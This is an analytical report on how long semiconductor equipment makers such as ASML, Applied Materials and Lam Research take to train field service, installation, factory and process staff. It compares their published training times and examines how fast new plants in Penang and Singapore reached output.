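# How long semiconductor toolmakers take to train engineers and technicians, and what AI could change

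## Who builds and maintains chipmaking tools, and what counts as competent?

Semiconductor toolmakers build the machines, called tools, that chip factories, called fabs, use to make chips. Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon that go through hundreds of steps in many kinds of tool. Lithography tools print the circuit pattern with light, deposition tools add thin layers of material, and etch tools remove material to match the pattern. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography. Its older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and it is the only company that sells the newer, more complex machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Etch and deposition tools are the main business of the American company Lam Research and a large part of the business of Applied Materials, also American.

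The people who build, install, repair and develop chipmaking tools need months or years to learn the work. Demand is growing faster than the workforce: Applied Materials (2026) reported 25% more revenue and 8% more employees than a year earlier for the quarter that ended in July 2026. If that continues, the time it takes to train people could limit how many tools the industry can build and keep running. To interpret a training time, one needs to know which job it refers to and what the learner must be able to do at the end.

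### From parts to a working tool

Toolmakers buy many of their parts. Applied Materials' *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US regulator, describes the company's manufacturing as mainly the assembly, integration and testing of parts and subassemblies, and counts contract manufacturers among its suppliers. ASML sold 535 systems in 2025 and had 5,100 suppliers of all kinds, according to its *Strategic report*. So a toolmaker's own factory largely needs people who can put a machine together and prove that it works.

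ASML's job advertisement *EF EXE Manufacturing Qualification* describes how the company builds its most advanced EUV machines, the EXE series. The factory splits each machine into main modules, which teams build and test in parallel to save time. Some modules then go to a cabin in the cleanroom, where a crew assembles them into a complete machine, tests it, takes it apart and ships it to the customer. Others ship as soon as they pass a factory acceptance test, and final assembly happens in the customer's fab. The cabin route requires assembling the same machine twice. Direct shipment avoids one assembly, but it presumably means that the crew in the fab is the first to encounter any fault that appears only when the modules run together.

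In the fab, engineers connect the tool to power, cooling, gases and vacuum, and align it. They then calibrate and test it until it meets the specification agreed with the customer, a stage called qualification. Service then continues for years. ASML offers repair, spare parts, performance tuning, upgrades and relocation to another site, and it fills more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours. ASML says a stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of euros a minute. Even at 1,000 euros a minute, a day's stop would cost 1.4 million euros, so a fab has good reason not to let a learner work on a machine alone.

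Service is also a large part of the business. In October 2025, Applied Materials' service division held $7.1 billion of the company's $15.0 billion backlog of orders and contracts, about as much as the division that sells new systems. People who don't work for toolmakers do some of the repairs, since customers can maintain their own tools or hire a third party.

### The jobs along the way

Assemblers and manufacturing technicians build the modules. They work from written instructions and must be able to complete a known step alone, which means fitting the part, connecting it, checking it and recording the result. At Applied Materials, a new assembler needs a training sign-off before doing any task that involves a critical skill, managers there told *Training* magazine for its undated profile *Eye on Innovation*. An assembler therefore becomes competent one skill at a time, and can be fully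 productive on one module while still a beginner on the next.

Testing the assembled tool takes more judgement. ASML expects a qualification engineer to adjust, calibrate and test modules and whole machines, investigate technical problems, and escalate any that the team cannot solve. Applicants need a bachelor's degree in a field such as applied physics or mechatronics and at least two to three years of hands-on assembly and qualification work, and ASML strongly prefers people who have worked as ASML technicians. Training times measured from the day of hiring leave out this earlier experience.

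An installation engineer assembles the delivered tool at the customer's fab and brings it to specification. Much of the work resembles what is done at the toolmaker's factory, but the tool's designers are not nearby. The engineer follows a standard sequence and has to notice, without help, when the result of one step is slightly off before starting the next.

After the handover, field service engineers maintain and repair the tool inside the fab. ASML's recruitment page *Customer Support* describes its frontline engineer as a generalist and the customer's first contact. The job includes preventive maintenance, such as replacing worn parts on a schedule. Corrective maintenance, the repair of a tool that has failed or drifted, is harder because the engineer has to work out what is wrong before any instructions apply. To do it alone, an engineer must be able to restore the tool safely, show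 that it is fit for production again, and recognise when to call for help.

That call goes to second-line support. ASML's technical experts each know one section of the machine in depth and advise frontline staff remotely, though some second-line engineers work on site. ASML (2025) describes one in Chandler, Arizona, whose job is to keep the EUV machines running and liaise with customers. Second-line engineers have to solve problems that a competent colleague could not, often from data and a description over the phone.

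Process engineers are responsible for what the tool does to the wafer. On an etch tool, they look after the recipe, which is the combination of gases, pressure, temperature and power that gives the right shape at the right speed. They must be able to tell from wafer measurements whether the recipe or the hardware is at fault. In lithography, ASML's applications specialists do comparable work, tuning machines to a customer's production needs.

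Design engineers develop the next tool and improve the current one. A design engineer who works independently can take charge of part of the machine and predict how changing it will affect the rest. The size of that part depends on how the company organises its engineers, which ASML is changing. Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the company planned to assign most engineers to specific products and modules, with a net loss of about 1,700 positions. Manufacturing and customer support were to keep growing. A narrower role should be quicker to learn, but it gives an engineer less practice at considering the machine as a whole.

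### How many people do this work

ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research together employ roughly 108,000 people. ASML had a workforce of more than 44,500 in September 2026, according to Hsiao (2026) in *ASML chooses Netherlands for major expansion after warning it could build abroad*. Applied Materials had about 38,900 regular full-time employees in late July 2026. *Lam Research Corp*, an undated Morningstar stock profile, lists 24,300 employees for Lam. That number is second-hand and the least certain of the three, but the profile already gives June 2027 as the end of Lam's fiscal year, so it is probably recent.

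Far fewer of these employees repair tools. Applied Materials had more than 9,000 engineers in its service organisation when Training magazine profiled it, around the company's fiscal year 2024. ASML has more than 9,500 customer support engineers. These engineers make up a little over a fifth of each company's workforce, though the shares are approximate because both figures are older than the workforce totals. The other employees include factory staff and developers, as well as people in sales, finance and administration, who don't need training on the tools.

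ASML has nearly two support engineers for each of the more than 5,000 lithography machines they look after. Fabs run day and night, so these engineers have to be split across several shifts. If the ratio held, every hundred machines added to the world's fabs would require about 190 more support engineers. It may not hold, because the average covers old DUV machines as well as new EUV ones, which are more complex and probably need more attention. Even so, demand for service labour follows the number of tools installed in fabs, which rises in any year when customers install more machines than they retire.

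### Four places to stop the clock

Time to competence is the time from hiring until a person can do a stated set of tasks without supervision. For a field service engineer there are at least four sensible places to stop the clock:

- The engineer has finished the initial course and passed its tests.
- The engineer can do simple scheduled maintenance alone.
- The engineer can cover a shift alone, which means dealing with the common faults and escalating the rest.
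- The engineer can diagnose rare faults, including ones that no manual describes.

People choose the definition of competence that suits their purpose. A training school counts graduates, so it quotes the length of the course. A service manager with a night shift to fill cares about when a new engineer can work alone. A customer whose machine has been down for three days wants someone who has seen the fault before.

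These points can be far apart. Applied Materials plans its training on what it calls the 70/20/10 model, in which 70% of learning happens on the job, 20% through colleagues and 10% in formal training. This is a planning rule, not a measurement, but it suggests that the company expects most learning to come after the course ends.

Rare faults are hard to learn to fix because engineers seldom meet them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a certain fault strikes each machine once in ten years and a team looks after ten machines. The team then meets the fault about once a year. If five shifts share the cover, each engineer is on duty for it about once in five years, and a course can add to that experience only by staging the fault on a training tool or in a simulator. An expert who receives the difficult cases from two hundred machines would see the same fault twenty times a year. This is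 why toolmakers keep a second line of support, where a few experts see enough rare faults to learn from them. The example also suggests that a new engineer can start covering shifts much sooner if there is a good second line to call.

Competence is also specific to a particular tool. Applied Materials maintains many types and models of tool, and it certifies its engineers for specific equipment. Someone who can handle nearly any fault on one deposition tool will still need time to learn an etch tool, though surely less than a newcomer would. A single figure for "training a field service engineer" averages over these differences too.

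### How Applied Materials scores its engineers

Applied Materials has gone further than most in scoring competence. Training magazine describes the company's original system, in which local mentors rated each field service engineer by hand on hundreds of tasks, from 0 to 3. A score below 1 meant "in progress", at least 1 meant "capable", at least 2 meant "proficient", and 3 meant "expert". A manager could see from the resulting profile that an engineer was, for example, expert at changing a pump but still in progress at diagnosing a robot that misplaces wafers. The ratings took up a lot of the mentors' time, and two mentors could well disagree about the same engineer.

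The company has since replaced the ratings with an automatic score. A model uses corrective maintenance records to rate each engineer on measures such as speed, accuracy and repetition, allowing for job grade and the equipment the company has certified the engineer to work on. The company uses these scores to calculate a "time to proficiency" for new hires, which it tracks quarterly. In fiscal 2024 it was 190 days. Managers can also break down the repair cases by subassembly and symptom to see where an engineer needs more training.

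To check the model, the training department compared its scores with manual ones for more than 800 engineers. On a three-point scale, the automatic scores averaged 2.03 and the manual ones 1.99, so the model's scores were neither much lower nor much higher overall than the managers'. The close averages are weaker evidence that the model scored individuals correctly. If managers gave two engineers a 1 and a 3, and the model gave the same two a 3 and a 1, both averages would be 2, but the model would be wrong about both people. The magazine does not report how far the scores differed for each engineer, which would show how well the model scored individuals. The company also made the comparison after fine-tuning the model. If it tuned the model on manual scores for the same engineers, the averages would almost certainly have been close.

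The score is also hard to use as a measure of learning time. An average near 2 puts the group as a whole at the threshold of proficiency, but new hires start well below that and have few repairs on record. The score is therefore likely to be least reliable for the people whose progress "time to proficiency" is meant to track. And because the company compares engineers with peers of the same grade, a beginner and a veteran who both score 2 may not have the same ability.

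Repair records capture some of an engineer's work badly and miss some of it entirely. They cover corrective maintenance, which excludes installation, scheduled maintenance and the teaching that a workforce needs to grow. An engineer who prevents a failure leaves no repair to score. One who quickly hands a baffling case to the second line may have done the right thing, but whether this raises their score depends on how the model counts escalated cases. Managers tend to give the worst faults to their best people, who then look slow unless the model corrects for difficulty. Engineers also get the most practice on common faults, so one can reach the company's mark for proficiency without ever having met the kind of fault that stops a machine for three days.

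## How long does training take in each role?

Published training times for new field service engineers range from three to 18 months. Most of the variation comes from how companies define the end of training, but the type of tool and the recruit's existing skills also matter. Fewer figures are available for installation engineers and factory technicians, and no toolmaker seems to have published one for design engineers.

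Few of these figures are measurements. ASML gave its two main ones while opening training centres, when a company has some reason to stress how hard the work is to learn. Others come from job advertisements, where a long training programme is part of what the company offers applicants. Only Applied Materials describes how it measures the time, and it did so for Training magazine, which gives awards for corporate training. The magazine ranked the company second in 2025 and profiled the top five in its March issue, so the profile with the 190-day figure is probably from early that year (Training magazine, 2025).

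### Field service engineers

The longest training time ASML gives is for EUV machines. When it opened an EUV training centre in Tainan, Taiwan, ASML (2020) said a novice needs 18 months to become a mature engineer who can work independently. ASML did not explain how it arrived at this number or who decides that an engineer is mature. Working independently most likely means covering a shift alone, since even ASML's experienced engineers hand hard cases to the second line.

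Five years later ASML gave a much shorter time for a simpler task. In November 2025 it opened an academy in Phoenix, Arizona, to train engineers who service its machines. Cherney reported for Reuters that ASML needs three to six months to train engineers for simple maintenance, and that training for more complex repairs can take longer. Both figures may be right even if ASML hasn't shortened its training, because an engineer who can replace worn parts on schedule after four months may well need another year before working alone on a machine that has stopped.

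The learners may also differ in experience. Clayton Patch, an ASML vice president, told Reuters that the ideal candidates for service jobs have often worked on fighter jets in the US Navy or Air Force. These recruits have already spent years maintaining complicated equipment under strict procedures, but ASML counts their training time only from when it hires them. The 18-month figure is for a novice, who may come straight from university.

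The Phoenix figure also may not hold for ASML's newest EUV machines, which the industry calls High-NA. When the academy opened, ASML was still training High-NA engineers in the Netherlands, according to *ASML Launches Engineering Academy in Phoenix*, a shortened reprint of a Reuters story.

Applied Materials has published three different training times for new field service engineers. The shortest is three months, for university graduates. *Field Service Engineer Program* (2025), a recruitment leaflet, describes this training, which ends with a certificate for the graduate's first role. The graduate then goes to work at a customer's site in North America, according to the programme's web page. The certificate therefore marks when an engineer may start working in a fab, with most of the learning on the job still to come.

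In fiscal 2019, new hires in general at Applied Materials took 133 days from hiring to certification, against a goal of 150, according to Training magazine's *Training Top 125 Best Practice*. A new hire first takes up to 28 online courses of about an hour each on a family of products. Many of the product courses that follow last eight to ten weeks. For its high-volume products, the company had added two to four weeks of practice on the most labour-intensive tasks. Together, the product course and extra practice take 10 to 14 weeks. If the 133 days are calendar days, that leaves five to nine weeks for everything else, including the online courses, the sign-offs and any wait for a place on a course.

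How much a certified engineer can do depends on the level of the certificate. Applied Materials has five, which Training magazine's *Path to Productivity*, an undated profile with results for fiscal 2022, describes as follows:

- Level 1 covers simple daily tasks, frequent preventive maintenance and the easiest parts of an installation.
- Level 2 covers starting up a newly installed tool.
- Level 3 covers normal and advanced shift work, including common repairs.
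- Level 4 covers infrequent problems, advanced installation and support for the shift lead.
- Level 5 is for specialists in a particular technology, product or advanced service.

Training magazine does not report how long each level takes to reach or which level the new hires of 2019 had reached after 133 days. If it was Level 1, they were still far from being able to cover a shift. Each certificate is also narrow. In 2019 Applied Materials had 625 certificates covering more than 60,000 separate tasks, or roughly a hundred tasks each.

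The certificate seems to reflect some real skill. Training magazine compared engineers who had trained and certified in fiscal 2019 with engineers who had not. The certified engineers averaged 8.6 hours on preventive maintenance, compared with 12.3 for the others, and 7.1 hours on installation tasks, compared with 8.6. But managers choose whom to send on a course, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The article also reports an 18.5% reduction in labour hours, although the totals it gives, 9.7 and 8.3 hours, are only 14% apart.

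The third figure is the "time to proficiency", the measure based on repair records. Training magazine reports that Applied Materials cut it from 200 to 190 days in fiscal 2024, saving more than $2 million. This is the best evidence on how long a field service engineer takes to learn the job, because it uses what engineers did on real repairs and covers new hires as a group. The magazine doesn't specify whether 190 days means calendar days, a little over six months, or working days, about nine months.

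The 5% improvement is harder to interpret. Applied Materials replaced its mentors' manual ratings with the automatic score at around this time. If the 200 days came from the old ratings and the 190 from the new score, the new way of measuring could explain part of the change. A different mix of recruits, such as more of them going to simple tools, would also change the average.

Chance could also account for some of the ten-day fall. The reported saving of $2 million from ten days is $200,000 a day. If a new engineer costs $500 a day, which is an assumption, about 400 new hires were involved. If we also assume that their individual times typically differed from the average by 60 days, chance alone would shift the yearly average by about four days from one year to the next. The fall is probably larger than chance alone would produce, but on these numbers the true improvement could be only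 a few days.

Certification took 133 days in 2019 and proficiency took 190 days in 2024, but the difference doesn't mean training had become slower. New hires get a certificate by completing a course, while a proficiency score requires a record of actual repairs, which they mostly do after the course.

KLA, an American company that makes tools for inspecting and measuring wafers, has published times for only the early part of its training. In one article, KLA describes up to 12 weeks of hands-on product training for new service engineers and installers, starting as soon as they get their laptops. Later in the same article, though, KLA says recruits take months of online courses before they work on tools at a training centre. According to a second article, KLA taught everything in person until pandemic travel restrictions forced it to move part of the teaching online, and in about 2023 new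 engineers still trained virtually for several months before going to a centre. The 12 weeks may cover only the product training, or they may date from an earlier version of the programme.

KLA does not say in either article how long recruits take to work independently, and such a figure would be hard to define for a company with so many products. KLA makes more than 200 types of product, and over half of the roughly 50,000 KLA tools in use are more than 18 years old. A recruit's first course can cover only a small part of this range. Eddie Miller, a KLA engineer in Oregon, has worked at the company for 22 years and still trains to keep up with new tools.

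The figures from all these companies fit together as stages in one career, but the sequence is inferred from different companies and tools because nobody has published data that follow the same engineers throughout. A recruit earns a first certificate after about three months and can do simple maintenance between three and six months. At a little over six months, if Applied Materials counts calendar days, a typical recruit handles common repairs well enough to reach the company's target score. Recruits can work independently on an EUV machine at about 18 months, and may well do so sooner on a simpler etch or deposition tool. No toolmaker has given a figure for how long it takes to learn to diagnose rare faults.

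### Installation engineers and the training year

Engineers hired to install ASML's EUV machines in Ireland, Israel, Germany and Belgium spend their first year in an international training programme, according to an undated ASML advertisement preserved on a job board. They spend part of that year in Asia and travel more than 80% of the time. After that, they install, upgrade and relocate machines.

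ASML matches each installation recruit to one of three specialities. A pre-installation team makes sure the customer's factory is ready before the machine arrives. Mechanical installers then unpack the modules, assemble them in about three weeks, switch the machine on and look for faults. The last group qualifies the machine and hands it over to customer support. The year of training therefore prepares an engineer for one part of an installation, although ASML promises to teach trainees "all the details" of the newest machines.

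New installers can learn only where there are machines to work on, so ASML's recruits travel to train at sites that already have EUV machines. They also get few chances to practise. An engineer who went straight from one mechanical assembly to the next could take part in only about 17 a year, and the real number must be far lower, because machines arrive when customers order them and have their buildings ready. A service engineer in a busy fab can repeat a common maintenance task much more often. So how long an installer's training takes probably depends on the delivery schedule as well as on how fast the person learns.

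Two advertisements for field service engineers also include a year of training in Taiwan. ASML's *CS - EUV Field Service Engineer* is for a job in Taichung, but the recruit spends the first year training on the job in Kaohsiung, another Taiwanese city. Lam offers a year of what it calls immersive training with mentors in Taiwan before a posting to Arizona. Lam's engineers both repair and install tools, and this appears to be the only training time the company has stated for any role. Both companies presumably choose these places because a new site has too few tools in operation, or too few experienced people, to teach beginners.

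A year is also a convenient length for a posting because it suits housing contracts, work permits and budgets, and a company can promise it to every recruit. Some people will be ready after eight months, while others will need more than twelve. The companies also don't expect someone who has finished the year to manage alone. ASML's engineer in Taichung handles defined, regular problems independently and escalates the others, and Lam's engineer relies on more experienced colleagues to judge how serious a malfunction is. This is consistent with ASML's figure of 18 months for independent work on EUV machines, which would leave about six months of further learning at the home site.

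ASML does not expect its installation engineers to stay in the role for long. Its job advertisement for engineers who install its most advanced EUV machines, *EXE System Install Engineer*, mentions a "gentlemen's agreement" that they can move to another role in the company after three years. It also says that many other departments want people with this experience. The job involves 60% to 80% travel and changing shifts, so many engineers are probably glad to move.

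The three-year norm and the year of training strongly affect how many engineers ASML must recruit. An engineer who spends the first of three years training installs machines for only two. To keep 100 trained installers at work, ASML would have to train 50 new ones every year. If people stayed for five years, 25 would be enough. This calculation combines figures from two advertisements and assumes that everyone leaves after exactly three years. The EXE job requires two to three years of earlier experience, so training for it may take less than a year. If it took six months, ASML would need 40 new installers a year.

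Installers who leave the role take their skill to another part of ASML. Someone who has installed EUV machines for two years will be useful in customer support or in the factory, where installers already help integrate systems when they aren't abroad. But the installation team has to keep teaching beginners, and has few people with long experience to do it.

### Assemblers and technicians in the factory

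Applied Materials runs an apprenticeship for assemblers and technicians at its factory in Austin, Texas. It began as an agreement with the National Institute for Innovation and Technology (NIIT), a non-profit organisation that sets up training for the American chip industry. The programme is competency-based, so apprentices finish when they have demonstrated the required skills rather than after a fixed number of hours (NIIT, 2022). Neither partner gave a typical duration. Texas Workforce Commission's *ApprenticeshipTexas Helps Applied Materials Build Skilled Talent Pipelines* (2025) credits the state's programme with helping the company to bring in technicians quickly, but gives no figure. In the same article, Clara Neri-Mejia, a training manager at Applied Materials, says the consistent standard lets the company use a technician trained in Austin at any of its sites.

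*Apprenticeship Program Summary Sheet* (Giacomotto, 2024) sets out the official standards for a similar apprenticeship for hardware technicians at Applied Materials in Santa Clara, California. The term is two years, with 2,736 hours of on-the-job learning and at least 144 hours of classes a year. Apprentices must master 57 competencies, from reading job specifications and assembling equipment to recognising defects and following basic troubleshooting guides.

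The two-year term is weak evidence of how long the work takes to learn. The total of 2,736 hours is exactly 57 times 48, so the standards probably allow 48 hours for each competency, from keeping a work area clean to solving a mechanical problem. The competencies are also general enough to suit most factories, and none mentions a vacuum chamber or a wafer-handling robot. At 2,000 working hours a year, 2,736 hours is about 16 months of full-time work, which is less than the two-year term.

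Apprentices' wages suggest that they are useful well before they finish training. Pay starts at $22.40 an hour, 83% of the $27.00 they reach in steps by completion. Local competition for workers also affects wages, but a company would be reluctant to pay so much to someone who produced almost nothing for two years. Becoming a mentor takes longer than becoming a technician, because the standards require at least three years of experience to supervise an apprentice.

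Applied Materials has also built software called OJT2 to manage training on the factory floor. It searches the manufacturing instructions for critical skills and groups those that different jobs share. When a worker reaches an instruction that requires one of these skills, the software lists colleagues qualified to teach it. It then tracks how both the worker and the trainer perform. The company introduced its compulsory sign-offs for critical tasks together with this system.

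In the first year with OJT2, reports of defective material fell by more than 9%, the quantity of scrap by more than 8% and the cost of scrap by more than 30%, according to Training magazine. The company estimated the benefit in Austin at over $550,000. The cost of scrap fell much more than the quantity, so the average scrapped item was about a quarter cheaper than before. Workers may have made fewer mistakes on expensive parts, or the year before may have included a few very costly mistakes. The magazine does not report how many tools the factory built in each year, and building fewer tools would mean fewer defects even without better training.

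The results cover the quality of the work but don't show whether people learned faster. A compulsory sign-off could slow a beginner down at first, since a qualified trainer has to be available, but it may save time later if the beginner has less work to redo.

The closest thing to a training time for ordinary factory recruits comes from an Applied Materials job advertisement for a factory trainer, who is expected to speed up each new hire's "time to contribution" over the first twelve weeks on the manufacturing floor. The company apparently expects recruits to make much of their progress in that period. But twelve weeks is how long the coaching lasts, and a typical recruit may take more or less time to be able to work alone.

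No measured training time for factory staff at ASML or Lam seems to be public. In its job advertisement *Assembler Technician*, ASML asks for a vocational qualification and at least two years of hands-on experience with machines or similar equipment, but doesn't require experience in the chip industry. New assemblers get a structured introduction, then learn through coaching and written instructions. In a Dutch advertisement, ASML says its technicians are ready for the work after training at the company's academy.

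A new assembler with some mechanical background probably does simple, signed-off steps within weeks and contributes a useful amount within about three months. Learning a wide range of modules could take a year or two. I estimated these times from the apprenticeship and the twelve weeks of coaching, and someone with access to OJT2's records could measure them.

### Process engineers

Applied Materials trains new graduates for six to eight months to become process engineers who work with customers. According to Training magazine, the program combines classes, online courses, hands-on instruction, simulators and independent projects. Israel Ne'eman, who heads the company's field training technology, told the magazine that managers have said in testimonials that these graduates can immediately match the results of an employee with more than two years in the job.

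If that were right, the programme would shorten the learning by two-thirds or more. It would also imply that a process engineer without such training needs over two years to reach the same level, and few other first-hand statements address how long the role takes to learn. But testimonials are poor evidence for an effect of this size. The managers knew who had been through the programme, and the company used their view to claim more than $8 million in avoided costs. The graduates may also have been stronger candidates than earlier recruits. "Results" could mean anything from preparing a customer presentation to fixing a failing recipe, and a well-trained graduate could be as good as a two-year employee at the first but far worse at the second.

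Applied Materials has advertised a longer programme for process technicians, an 18-month apprenticeship at its research facility in Sunnyvale, California. Apprentices work with a mentor in a cleanroom and take college courses, and at the end they receive a nationally recognised credential and college credit. The engineers already have a degree when they start training, whereas the apprentices earn part of theirs during the programme, so the difference in length doesn't show that technicians take longer to train.

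There seems to be no company figure for how long ASML's applications specialists or Lam's process engineers take to train. The gap is serious in Lam's case because developing etch and deposition recipes is central to what the company sells.

### Design engineers and the experience that employers ask for

No toolmaker appears to have published a measured training time for design engineers. In *7 practical ways you can grow and develop at ASML*, Lalou (2023) tells recruits that they will need time to get up to speed with the technology and that on-the-job training is the standard. She also reports that the average employee spent 50 hours in formal training in 2022, about 3% of a working year. The average includes office staff and experienced employees, so a new engineer may have spent much more time in class. Even so, most of what design engineers learn at ASML must come from their work and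 their colleagues.

Design probably takes longer to learn than service because engineers wait longer to see the results of their work. A service engineer usually finds out within hours whether a repair has worked. A design engineer who changes a module may wait months for someone to build and test it, and longer still to learn how it holds up in a customer's fab. If one round of design and testing took a year, an engineer would see only three results in three years. Simulation and work on small parts shorten the wait, and an engineer can be useful on a narrow task much earlier, though how much earlier is unknown.

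In its job advertisement for a senior field service engineer, Lam asks for at least 12 years of work experience with a bachelor's degree or 8 with a master's. These numbers look more like a rule for sorting applicants into grades than an estimate of how long the job takes to learn, because a master's degree usually takes one or two years but here replaces four years of work.

Other advertisements also give reason to doubt that the experience an employer asks for matches the time training takes. For its field service job in Taichung, ASML accepts candidates in three bands of experience, from less than a year up to nine years. It asks for two to three years for its EXE installation job, yet calls that role the perfect start to a career at the company. An employer can ask for more experience when applicants are plentiful and less when they are scarce, even though the job is just as hard to learn.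 Experience also includes years spent on unrelated equipment or on repeating tasks already mastered. The 12 years in Lam's advertisement are part of a description of the person the company wants to hire, not a minimum or maximum for how long it would take to train one.

### Stated training times by role

The table leaves out experience that employers ask for before hiring. "Measured" means the company tracked actual employees. The other times come from planned programme lengths or general statements.

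| Role | Company and date | Stated time | What the learner has reached by then | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field service engineer | Applied Materials, 2025 | 3 months | Certificate for a first role | Programme length, Applied Materials |
| Field service engineer | ASML, November 2025 | 3 to 6 months | Simple maintenance | Company statement, Cherney |
| Field service engineer | Applied Materials, fiscal 2019 | 133 days | Certification, level not given | Measured, Training magazine |
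| Field service engineer | Applied Materials, fiscal 2024 | 190 days, down from 200 | Set score based on repair records | Measured, Training magazine |
| Field service engineer | KLA, about 2023 | Several months | Ready for in-person training | Company article, KLA |
| Field service engineer | ASML, undated | 1 year | Start at the home site in Taichung | Job advertisement, ASML |
| Field service engineer | Lam, undated | 1 year | Start at the home site in Arizona | Job advertisement, Lam |
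| Field service engineer, EUV | ASML, August 2020 | 18 months | Independent work | Company statement, ASML |
| Installation engineer, EUV | ASML, undated | 1 year | Start of regular installation work | Job advertisement, ASML |
| Factory recruit | Applied Materials, undated | 12 weeks | End of the coaching period | Job advertisement, Applied Materials |
| Hardware technician | Applied Materials, January 2024 | 2 years | 57 general competencies | Apprenticeship standards, Giacomotto |
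| Process technician | Applied Materials, undated | 18 months | National credential | Job advertisement, Applied Materials |
| Process engineer | Applied Materials, about fiscal 2022 | 6 to 8 months | Work with customers | Programme length, Training magazine |
| Design engineer | ASML, Applied Materials and Lam | No known figure | | |

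## How fast have new sites in Malaysia, Singapore and Korea reached output?

We can check the training times that toolmakers state against how quickly new plants reach output. If a plant ships a product a year after its first workers arrived, the workers who built the product had at most a year to learn how. A slow start tells us much less about learning time, because a late building, missing parts or weak orders can delay output even when workers learn quickly.

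The two sites with fairly full public records are Lam Research's plant at Batu Kawan in Penang, Malaysia, and Applied Materials' Tampines campus in Singapore. ASML's new campus in Korea is different because it is for repair, training and office work.

### Lam Research in Penang

Lam chose Malaysia in September 2019, its vice-president of manufacturing, Mike Snell, said in an interview reprinted by MIDA, the Malaysian government's investment agency, in *Tech* (2020). MIDA's *Lam Research to Expand Global Footprint* (2020) announced the decision publicly in February 2020. Lam planned a 700,000-square-foot plant, with a first shipment by 2021 and up to about 350 jobs over three years.

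Lam's regional head, Andrew Goh, said in an interview for the industry association SEMI that construction began in May 2020 (Ng, 2020). Lam was already hiring that year, before the building was ready, and worked from a temporary site in Bayan Lepas, elsewhere in Penang.

The plant officially opened on 3 August 2021. At the ceremony, Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, said the company had grown from eight employees in Malaysia to 450 since starting there exactly a year earlier, according to Buletin Mutiara's *Lam Research marks an important milestone*. That is about 37 new people a month. Lam passed its three-year target of 350 within 18 months of announcing it. It had good reason to hurry, because its revenue in the June 2021 quarter was more than 45% higher than a year before.

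Lam expected to have about 600 employees by the end of 2021, which would have meant adding 30 a month. Malay Mail (2021) lists logistics and supply chain staff among the people Lam wanted, as well as production technicians and assemblers. The 2020 announcement also counted jobs in facilities, shipping and receiving. Lam has not published how many people worked in each role, so the number who had to learn assembly could be well below 450.

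MIDA's *Lam Research strengthens global manufacturing network with largest manufacturing facility in Malaysia* (2021), published in mid-September, mentions that Lam had already shipped the plant's first modules. The article is about the August opening, so the shipment probably came before then. Lam shipped the modules at most about 13 months after the first eight employees joined.

Workers had spent even less time in the new building. Buletin Mutiara gives May 2021 as the start of operations, which leaves about four months at most before the first shipment. The May date may refer to only part of the plant. The builders had only just finished the roof in March, and at that point MIDA's *Lam Research to start operations at RM1b Malaysian facility* (2021) gave the second half of the year as the expected start. A start later than May would make the time to the first modules even shorter. Nobody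 outside Lam can tell whether recruits had practised on modules at the temporary site.

Lam hired during construction, so the opening date is weak evidence of how long training took. Construction lasted about a year, and recruits who started early would have been ready by the opening whether they needed three months to learn or nine.

It is less clear whether, or when, Batu Kawan became Lam's largest plant by output. It was the largest by floor space from the day it opened, at more than 800,000 square feet. In December 2020 Snell expected it to be the largest by capacity too within five years. Archer said in 2022 that the ramp was on track and that the plant would be the largest in Lam's network once complete, but "not today", as quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Lam Research Is Outsourcing More Than 1/3 Of Their Manufacturing To Malaysia* (2022).

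Lam added an automated warehouse next door in May 2024. In the announcement, InvestPenang's *Lam Research Enhances its Batu Kawan, Penang Operations with State-of-the-Art Automated Warehouse* (2024), Lam called Batu Kawan its largest manufacturing facility, which may again refer to floor space. A month later, Kaur (2024) wrote in *SEMICON SEA 2024* that Lam was still working towards making the plant its highest-volume production site. So the plant had probably not reached that volume almost three years after opening. Lam doesn't appear to have announced a date since.

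Tim Archer told the US Senate in March 2022 that 67% of Lam's manufacturing footprint was in the United States (Archer 2022, *Testimony of Tim Archer*). SemiAnalysis had estimated from company and county records that Batu Kawan increased Lam's manufacturing and warehouse space by nearly 50%, which would make it nearly a third of the new total. If both figures described the same floor space, Lam's plants in Korea, Taiwan and Austria would have almost none. Either SemiAnalysis's estimate is too high or Archer was measuring something else, such as production.

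The plant's current headcount is not public either. The latest figure is the roughly 600 workers that Lam planned for the end of 2021, which SemiAnalysis repeated in 2022. SemiAnalysis expected them to make billions of dollars' worth of equipment a year. If "billions" means at least $2 billion, that is over $3 million per worker, compared with about $1 million for Lam as a whole in 2022. The plant may have ended up with more workers, which would lower the ratio, but a gap of this kind is to be expected at a plant that assembles parts bought from suppliers to designs made elsewhere. With output per worker this high, Lam could add a lot of output by training a few hundred people, so even a very fast ramp at Batu Kawan would not show that a toolmaker can train thousands quickly.

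### Applied Materials in Singapore

When Applied Materials broke ground for an expansion in Singapore in December 2022, it had operated there since 1991 and already had more than 2,500 employees there, along with its largest factory outside the United States, according to Applied Materials (2022). Lim reported in *Applied Materials to build new $600 mil facility in Singapore by 2024* that the new building in Tampines would have about 700,000 square feet, including more than 200,000 square feet of cleanroom, and would open by 2024.

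Applied Materials (2026) described the campus as already operating at volume production when it officially opened in June 2026. The Star's *Applied Materials to double S’pore manufacturing and headcount* (2024) reported in June 2024 that the plant had started operations earlier that year. Applied Materials therefore took at most 24 to 29 months to reach volume production. It may have taken far less, since the company didn't say when it reached that level or how much output it counts as "volume".

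Staff growth is easier to measure. Applied Materials added more than 2,000 workers in Singapore in roughly two years and expects to have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026 (Subhani, 2026, *US chip equipment giant Applied Materials to grow S’pore workforce past 5,000*). An increase from 3,000 to 5,000 workers in two years is growth of about 29% a year.

Starting from an earlier headcount gives a similar growth rate. The Star reported a workforce of over 2,500 in June 2024. If it was exactly 2,500 then and reaches 5,000 two and a half years later, it will have grown by 32% a year. All of these headcounts are rounded, so the growth rate can't be stated more precisely than "about 30% a year".

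At the opening in June 2026, Singapore's deputy prime minister put the workforce at more than 2,000 (Gan, 2026, *Speech By Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong*), which doesn't seem to fit the company's own numbers. If that was a current count, Applied Materials would have to hire nearly 3,000 people in the following six months. The speech probably used an old or very cautious figure, and the company's numbers are the better guide.

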